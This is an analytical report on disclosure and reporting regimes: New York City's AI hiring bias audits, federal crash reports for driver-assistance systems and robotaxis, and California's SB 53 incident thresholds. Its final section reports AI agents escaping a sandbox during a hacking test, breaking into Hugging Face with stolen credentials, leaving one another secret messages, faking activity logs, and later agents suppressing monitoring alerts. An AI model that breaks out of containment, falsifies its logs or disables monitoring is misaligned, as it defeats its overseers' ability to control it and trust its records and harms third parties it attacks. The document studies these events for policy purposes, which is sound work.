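Finally, at least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must notify applicants who live in the city. It can do this on its website, in the job posting, or by mail or email. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

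The law doesn't require any particular result. In one of the city's sample audits, for a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that figure and keep using the tool. But under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so an employer that posts a low ratio may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit.

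### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job applicant would. The search took place in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students checked 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The team confirmed that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice.

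Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5%. We can't conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why an employer's documents might be missing:

- It doesn't use an automated tool.
- It doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool isn't covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
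- It has an audit and has chosen not to post it.
- It sends the notice by email or post.
- It posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look.

Some missing bias audits are breaches and others are legal, but outsiders can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many the law covers.

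The team also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That might mean the law had worked, or that the employer preferred to avoid an audit. Another had posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

Some employers appear to withhold bad results. One had taken down its audit before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, though they also write that 96% were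 above it, which doesn't quite match. The auditors' accounts are consistent with employers withholding bad results, but they are recollections rather than counts.

Withholding an audit could make financial sense for an employer. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Applicants also can't treat a missing audit as a bad sign, because the employer may not have needed one. Dye's theory predicts that firms will stay silent when outsiders have that kind of doubt.

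### Inside the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Gerchick and another team member worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code.

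| What the team found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No identifiable date of first use, which employers must post | 86% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the city's formula divides by the highest rate. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate.

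The 53% figure counts audits, while the figure of nine low ratios in 386 counts individual ratios, so the two don't contradict each other. A full audit has 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one. The larger study also includes later audits and ones that only vendors had posted. Its result shows that some audits with low ratios do get published, so not every employer and vendor withholds unfavorable audits.

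Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. The ratio would rise to 1.21 if they were all women whom the tool selected.

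Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation for every audit that gave the number of unknown applicants. In the worst case, where the unknown applicants all belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The team acknowledges that this case is unlikely. When it assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Some audits lacked sex or race data for more than half of their applicants, so their published ratios may be of little use for judging the tool.

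Employers without enough real applicants may use invented or borrowed "test data", and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the scores can't be used to assess the tool. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear".

The median rule can also hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women are above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The employer can post the 0.92 and still comply fully. Like this one, most of the weaknesses Gerchick and colleagues identified were allowed by the rules.

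### How pooling hides a low ratio

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Here is what that can do to an employer whose own results are poor:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 0.98 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 (50%) | 520 of 1,100 (47.3%) | 0.95 |

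Employer A can post the 0.95 ratio. Even if Employer B had only about 110 applicants of each sex, with the same selection rates, it would still raise the pooled ratio to 0.80.

The city's rules allow an employer to rely on other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor its own data. Employer A would qualify by giving the auditor the records of its 200 applicants. It could do this even if it had enough data for its own audit, as one of the city's examples shows.

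Pooling helps when samples are small. An employer might have only eight applicants from some group, so one more rejection would change the ratio a lot, while combined data gives a steadier picture of how the tool performs in general. But employers set different cutoffs and hire for different jobs, so a tool that is fair on average can still produce unfair results at one company. A small sample is also unlikely to explain Employer A's gap, because chance alone would produce one that wide only about four times in a thousand. If employers had to post their own figures next to the pooled ones, readers would have the steadier data and could still see Employer A's ratio of 0.60.

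Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. This may be because the audits pooled data from several employers, which could be legal.

The rules also let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for such small groups are statistically unreliable. The auditor must explain the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted information for 20% of ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups. A tool could reject every Native American applicant for years, and no audit would have to report an impact ratio for them.

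### What the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. It covered the two years to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the HireVue ones that looked alike.)

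The 17 are only potential violations, since nobody has ruled on them. The department's count of one is weak evidence of compliance, though, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

The department had also taken its 32 companies from lists published by Cornell and the ACLU. Every company on those lists had posted an audit, so the department couldn't have caught an employer that owed one and posted nothing. To find those employers, it relied largely on complaints from the public, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

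The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check audits more thoroughly and consult technical experts. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The city is therefore still unlikely to contact an employer that posts nothing.

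That could change under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. The department has also proposed a rule that companies can't escape liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their software. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that three city agencies issued a joint statement on enforcing the law against AI.

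The department's largest case of the year was a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. No fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by late November 2026, more than three years after enforcement began.

### Impact assessments and public registers

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured written review of a system's likely effects, made before or during its use. It can cover much more than selection rates, including whether people can appeal a decision. Governments have so far tried these assessments mainly on their own systems.

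Canada's federal government has one of the most developed algorithmic impact assessments, compulsory since 2020 for new systems that make or support decisions about people. Officials fill in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk score places the system in one of four levels. A person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at Levels I and II.

The scores affect what a department has to do, and the officials running the project supply the answers that determine them. If their answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the risk score falls by 15%. For example, a system for sorting benefit claims that scores 58% is at Level III. If officials report enough safeguards, the score falls to about 49%, which is Level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The safeguards may justify this. Departments publish their answers,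 so an outsider can redo the arithmetic but can't easily tell whether the safeguards exist.

Few Canadian government systems have been through an algorithmic impact assessment. In 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when the federal government had published roughly twenty assessments. Many of the tools were older than the assessment requirement or didn't make decisions about individuals, so the gap is not a count of breaches.

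The UK uses a simpler form called an algorithmic transparency record, which describes how a tool works and who is responsible for it. It has no score and doesn't trigger further duties. The government made the records compulsory for central departments in February 2024. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 32 of the 87 public bodies that responded said they were already using AI, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. The register has grown since, but the requirement had little visible effect for most of its first year.

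US federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order. A Stanford University team reported in 2022 that roughly half or more of the agencies hadn't filed one. Filing had improved by December 2023, when the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 major agencies had together reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but 15 of the 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate entries.

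Since 2024, White House rules have required agencies to assess the impact of their riskier AI systems, and each agency decides which of its systems count. In the first inventories under those rules, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. That share may be about right, because a lot of government AI does routine office work. But an official can also avoid an assessment by classing a risky system as one that doesn't affect rights or safety.

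New York City's register of its own tools has the same weakness. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report the AI they use. The city answered that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but that count doesn't show how many went unreported.

Colorado was going to be the first big test of compulsory impact assessments for private companies. Its 2024 AI law required businesses to assess systems that make important decisions about people, such as hiring decisions, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. In May 2026 the state enacted a new law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has issued draft rules, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT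 Use*. Researchers therefore have no filings under the new law to study yet.

### Choosing whether to file and choosing what to write

Local Law 144 lets employers decide whether it covers them. It also lets employers and their auditors choose between pooled and separate data and leave out small groups. The evidence about what the audits contain is more precise, because researchers can read them, but letting employers decide whether they are covered probably does more damage.

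Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 had posted an audit. If at least 29 of the 267 (11%) were using a covered tool, more audits were missing than published. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread among large employers, although much of it may not be covered, because it doesn't score applicants or carries too little weight in hiring decisions. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

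A bad audit is easier to correct than a missing one. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations by rechecking companies that had already published audits. When an employer has posted nothing, an investigator must first find out what software it uses and how much weight its managers give the score.

The main evidence against this view is that 23 of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said the law didn't apply to them. If they were right and their situation is typical, few audits are missing, and the content of the published ones matters more. Only a regulator with access to the companies' records could settle this, and New York's regulator has declined to check.

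Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, which would remove most of the discretion over scope. Illinois is moving in that direction. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the state has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, and its draft rules would require notice whenever AI is used to "influence or facilitate" such a decision. That threshold is much lower than one requiring AI to outweigh every other criterion.

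If New York widened its audit requirement without changing what audits must contain, it would mostly get more audits like Employer A's. A cheaper first step would be to require every employer that uses scoring software to publicly name the software and explain why it does or doesn't need an audit. An employer could still lie about how much weight it gives the score, but it would have to do so in a signed statement that a former recruiter could contradict.

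## The record of driver-assistance and robotaxi crash reports

The federal crash-reporting order names every company that must file. Makers and operators of self-driving cars therefore have less choice than employers in New York City, who can decide for themselves that the bias-audit law doesn't cover them. The order went to 108 companies in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Disputes since then have mostly been about what the reports contain, how late they arrive and who can read them.

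### How the crash order works

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 on 29 June 2021 and replaced it six weeks later with NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order covers two kinds of technology:

- Driver assistance (Level 2): the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which it sells to private owners, are both Level 2 systems.
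- Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5): the system does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Robotaxis belong here even if a safety monitor sits in the car.

A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the window allows for the handover between car and driver, and for confusion about which of them is in control. The reports therefore include crashes in which the driver had already taken over, and some in which the driver tried to switch the system on but it did not engage.

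The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from a news story, a complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. NHTSA estimates that a report takes about two hours. Most fields hold short facts, such as the type of road or the car's speed. The narrative is a free-text field where the company describes what happened before, during and after the crash. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

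### What the 2025 amendment changed

In December 2024 it looked as if the order might disappear. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relayed a Reuters report that the president-elect's transition team had recommended repeal, and that Tesla strongly disliked the requirement. NHTSA kept the order but amended it from 16 June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* judged that the basic structure had survived and that some duties had become much lighter. The main differences from NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) are:

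| | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving a death, a hospital trip, or a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, with an update on the tenth | Report within five days |
| Driver-assistance crash with a tow-away but no airbag deployment or serious harm | Report within five days | No report |
| Minor automated-driving crash | Monthly report, however slight the damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |
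| Later updates | Any material new information | New information in nine listed fields, for serious crashes only |
| Month with nothing to report | A report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Fields a company may claim as confidential | Hardware and software versions, operating conditions, narrative | Name of the system version, operating conditions, narrative |

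Some of these changes only cut duplicate paperwork. But ending the monthly "nothing to report" filing removed a claim that somebody could prove false, and readers now can't tell a month without crashes from a month in which the company failed to file.

The new damage threshold also changes which crashes appear in the record. Nobody has to report a crash in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, but the operator has to report one in which the robotaxi does the same damage by backing into a pole. NHTSA sensibly wanted to filter out crashes that rarely point to a defect, but the remaining reports will make robotaxis look at fault more often than they are.

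NHTSA has not amended the order since. In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, it said it would keep the order in its current form and planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. Unless it does so, the reporting duty ends in April 2028.

### Seventeen robotaxi crashes

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. It reported three crashes from July. Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents* pointed out that Tesla had redacted all three narratives while competitors such as Waymo published theirs. By February 2026 the total was 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The public often could not tell from the reports who had hit whom.

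In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of its old reports without the confidentiality claims. This released all 17 narratives, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Going by the accounts that Electrek published:

- In eight crashes, somebody else hit the Tesla, which was standing still in six of them.
- In five, the automated system drove into something: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck.
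- In two, a remote operator was driving.
- One involved a dog that ran into the road, and one a punctured tyre that touched a kerb.

Electrek's conclusion that most of the crashes were not the system's fault depends on how one counts. Other road users hit the Tesla in slightly under half of them. The total reaches 12 of 17 only if one adds the crashes involving the remote operators, the dog and the puncture. Tesla also wrote all the narratives, and NHTSA doesn't require independent verification.

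In both remote-operator crashes, the car had stopped and the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator then drove one car into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury, and the other into a construction barricade at 9 mph. At other robotaxi services, remote staff typically advise the driving software and don't drive the car themselves, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

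While Tesla kept its narrative of the crash redacted, the public record showed a robotaxi hitting a fence with its automated system on. The redacted details helped Tesla, because they shifted blame from the software to the remote operator, but they also embarrassed it by revealing a weakness in its backup system.

This fits poorly with the unraveling theory, because anyone who assumed the worst about Tesla's silence would have been wrong about at least the eight crashes in which someone else hit its car. Electrek also found the pattern similar to Waymo's published reports, which suggests that Tesla withheld the narratives more out of habit than to hide unusually bad results. But 17 crashes are a small sample, and Tesla chose when to release the narratives. It may have released them because the record looked tolerable by then.

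The release also weakens Tesla's claim that competitors could exploit the text. In one crash, a truck drove into the back of a Tesla at a stop sign, and it is hard to see what a rival could learn from that. The remote-operator narratives reveal more about how the service works, but Tesla could have withheld those details and published the rest.

Tesla has since published at least one robotaxi narrative. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable report from Dallas in September 2026. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

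### Fatal crashes behind the redactions

Tesla has not extended this openness to its far more numerous driver-assistance reports. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, puts them at nearly 4,000, or about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. The federal records were still redacted in mid-November, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

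Electrek has identified some of the crashes from the fields that remain public. It converts the logged time to local time and looks for a news report of a fatal crash in the same city and month involving the same kind of car. It accepts a match only if no other crash fits. By October it had matched nine fatal crashes, none of which the news reports had connected with driver assistance. In an Ohio case, the local press had not identified the car as a Tesla.

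Two of the matches are closely similar. In Florida and then in Arizona, a Tesla was stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance recorded as on when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed its driver. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla redacted the reasons. The Florida troopers couldn't explain why the car had stopped. Investigators in each state had only one such crash to examine, so the similarity emerged only when somebody compared the federal entries.

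The matches don't show that the software caused the deaths, because the system may have been on 20 seconds before a crash and off at impact. In a Texas case, the car was going 104 mph and the police suspected a medical episode, so the missing narrative might show that the software wasn't at fault, as some of the robotaxi narratives did. Tesla sometimes releases such details. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, it said publicly that the driver had overridden the system. If Tesla chooses which cases to explain, the public will hear mainly about those that favour it.

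News reports can also reveal missing filings. Electrek noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was absent from the federal data, and the crash appeared in the next monthly release. Tesla may still have met the reporting deadline, which depends on when it learned of the crash.

### How the regulator used the reports

NHTSA receives the text that the public can't read, and has acted on it. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into how FSD performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility after finding four crashes in those conditions in the reports. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the investigation had grown to nine crashes, one fatal, and covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In the crashes it reviewed, the system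 did not warn drivers that poor visibility was impairing its cameras until immediately before impact, if at all.

A redacted report can therefore still help make cars safer, which is the best argument for letting companies keep some details from the public. That argument depends on the regulator having the staff and the will to read the reports. Without those details, researchers, insurers and other drivers can't check whether the regulator has missed a pattern.

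Late reports are also a problem for the regulator. Tesla reported the fatal crash in the visibility investigation on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened on 28 November 2023. The day after reporting it, Tesla began developing an update to the relevant warning system. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report similar crashes.

NHTSA has since opened another inquiry, AQ25002, into whether Tesla files crash reports on time and in full. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 10 October, lists more than 100 reports that Tesla may have filed late, some of them months after the crash. One of them is also among the seven crash reports listed in NHTSA's visibility investigation. NHTSA asks when Tesla first learned of each crash, what caused the delay, and whether service outages or faulty communication modules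 in the cars contributed. It also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash, covered by *The Independent*, that killed four people.

Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. In October 2026, Electrek still described Tesla as under investigation over its crash reporting, and no finding or penalty seems to be public. Broken equipment could explain many of the delays without any intent to hide crashes. But companies with such faults have little reason to hurry if the regulator takes more than a year to reach a conclusion.

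### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published a crash narrative that anyone could read, but it left out the most important fact, which was that the car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

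Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day described the other driver, the braking and the impact, but both that report and the ten-day update omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging on 3 October. Staff had intended to let officials see it on video, but poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

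California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. (Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video ten days earlier.) The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company later paid:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports
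- $500,000 as a criminal fine, after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the billions General Motors had invested in the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the service Cruise was trying to expand. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

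The Cruise narrative would have scored well on any measure of specificity. Readers of a redacted report at least know that something is missing, whereas Cruise's account looked complete. Officials learned that it wasn't because they eventually saw video the car had recorded. In 2026, NHTSA rejected calls for independent verification of crash reports, arguing that it would delay them and that the agency can investigate further when necessary. Delay is a fair objection to checking every report before it is submitted, but it doesn't rule out checking a random sample against the video afterwards.

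### Why crash counts mislead

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's driver-assistance crashes reached a monthly record of 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal. By late 2024 the company accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported under the order. These numbers don't show that Tesla's system is more dangerous than its competitors'. Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them.

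NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns readers about both problems. Companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Here is an invented example of how much that can matter:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 200 | 20 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 50 million |
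| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of its crashes the company learns about | 100% | 25% |
| Actual crashes | 200 | 80 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Company A reports ten times as many crashes, but Company B's system crashes eight times as often per mile.

Accounting for fault can also reverse a comparison. If a competitor's robotaxis had covered the same distance as Tesla's and had ten crashes, all caused by the automated system, the competitor would look safer because Tesla had 17 crashes. But Tesla's system caused only five of those, half as many as the competitor's. The public couldn't have made this comparison before May 2026, because the narratives containing the information about fault were redacted.

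Companies can also choose which crashes to count. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation to criticise Tesla's public claims about the safety of FSD. According to the letter, Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag had deployed and compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. If two identical fleets each had 100 tow-aways per 100 million miles, 40 of which also involved an airbag deployment, comparing the first fleet's 40 with the second's 100 would make the first fleet look 60% safer.

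Tesla also used a shorter time window than the federal order, counting a crash only if driver assistance was active within five seconds of impact. If a driver grabs the wheel ten seconds before impact because the car is heading for a barrier, the crash counts under the federal order but not in Tesla's statistics. The company compared its fairly new cars with the average car on US roads, which is older and has fewer safety features.

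The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet sizes and the methods behind companies' safety claims. NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is probably good enough for finding defects, since two cars stopping dead on a motorway deserve attention whatever the crash rate. But companies advertise their safety with figures that outsiders can't check, and a monthly mileage figure would make the published crash counts much more useful.

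### Who decides what stays secret

NHTSA sets strict requirements for claiming confidentiality. A company must bracket the exact words in the narrative that it wants to protect, and send the agency's lawyers a supporting letter, a certificate and both versions of the report. The agency then withholds the bracketed text until its chief counsel decides whether it is confidential, so a weak claim protects the text as well as a strong one until that decision. No ruling on Tesla's driver-assistance narratives appears to be public, and the senators asked NHTSA why it allows the redactions.

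NHTSA replied to similar complaints in May 2026 that federal law limits what it can release. The Supreme Court made that law more favourable to companies in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A company no longer has to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. It only has to show that it normally keeps the information private, at least where the government has promised privacy. NHTSA states that it makes no such promise for most of the form, but it lets companies claim confidentiality for the narrative. Under the 2019 test, it may not matter much that other companies publish the same kind of information.

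California's SB 53 handles redactions quite differently:

| | Federal crash order | SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports |
|---|---|---|
| What a company may withhold | Parts of three fields | Any passage, if it has a permitted reason |
| Permitted reasons | Confidential business information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws |
| Who receives the full text | NHTSA | Nobody automatically; the company keeps it for five years |
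| What the public sees instead | A standard notice | A description of what is missing and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits |
| Who reviews the claim | NHTSA's chief counsel | No assigned reviewer, though the attorney general can sue over violations |

SB 53 gives the public an explanation, but the state would have to ask for the full text to judge whether it was true. A company could also meet its duty to explain with boilerplate such as "We have removed commercially sensitive details."

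The two approaches would work better together. If Tesla had been required to give a public reason for each redaction, it would have had to explain why a description of a pickup truck hitting a parked or waiting car was commercially sensitive, and NHTSA could have compared that explanation with the narrative. The agency's planned regulation would be a good place to require such reasons and to set a deadline for the chief counsel's decisions.

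## The record of frontier AI incidents against reporting thresholds

When a model misbehaves, its developer first has to decide whether the event meets a legal definition, whereas a company that has to report car crashes rarely needs to ask whether a crash took place. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website. A California official testified that the state's incident law didn't require a report.

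OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking other systems because it was measuring how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the open internet. They got out, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers to their test, and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators found that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently related to this kind of test.

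### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
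3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The breach doesn't fit the first description, because no public account mentions stolen or altered weights. It comes closer to the second, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but the known damage is far below a billion dollars. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but the third description also requires a death or injury. It wouldn't apply even if a model broke into every hospital in California and copied the patient records, as long as nobody was hurt.

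On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was right about the first three descriptions.

The fourth threshold is open to argument because it doesn't require injury. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive way to defeat the developer's monitoring.

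The law's exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A developer that tests whether a model will secretly disable its monitor, for example, doesn't have to report it if the model does. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, and a model that falsified its logs went beyond what that test was designed to elicit. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with the safety filters off encourages a model to evade controls of every kind.

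The deception must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define a material increase. A few faked log entries don't obviously make a disaster with 50 victims more likely, but OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which suggests it saw a larger danger. A cautious lawyer would probably have told OpenAI to report the breach, though a court could reasonably find that the company had no duty to.

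Snow testified before METR published its findings in late August, so officials may not have known about the faked logs. The emergency office doesn't seem to have published a revised opinion.

A later discovery may fit the fourth description better. California sued OpenAI in November. According to the complaint, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI reported the discovery to the state.

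### Why the breach went unreported

A serious event might never reach the regulator because the legislature set the threshold too high, because the company reads the definition narrowly, or because the company arranged events to fall below the threshold. The legislature can fix the first problem by redrafting the law. The other two require an investigator with access to the company's records.

The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that California's threshold is too high. The state's emergency office agreed with OpenAI that the company had nothing to report, so its silence didn't depend on a strained reading of the law. The public had been led to expect broader reporting, because when Governor Newsom signed the law, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI systems as examples of what companies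 would have to report.

An investigator would need OpenAI's internal legal advice to show that the company read the definition narrowly. The investigator would need to know whether its lawyers considered the fourth description and what they knew about the faked logs at the time. Evidence that the lawyers had treated log-faking as reportable before July and changed their minds after the breach would be especially damaging.

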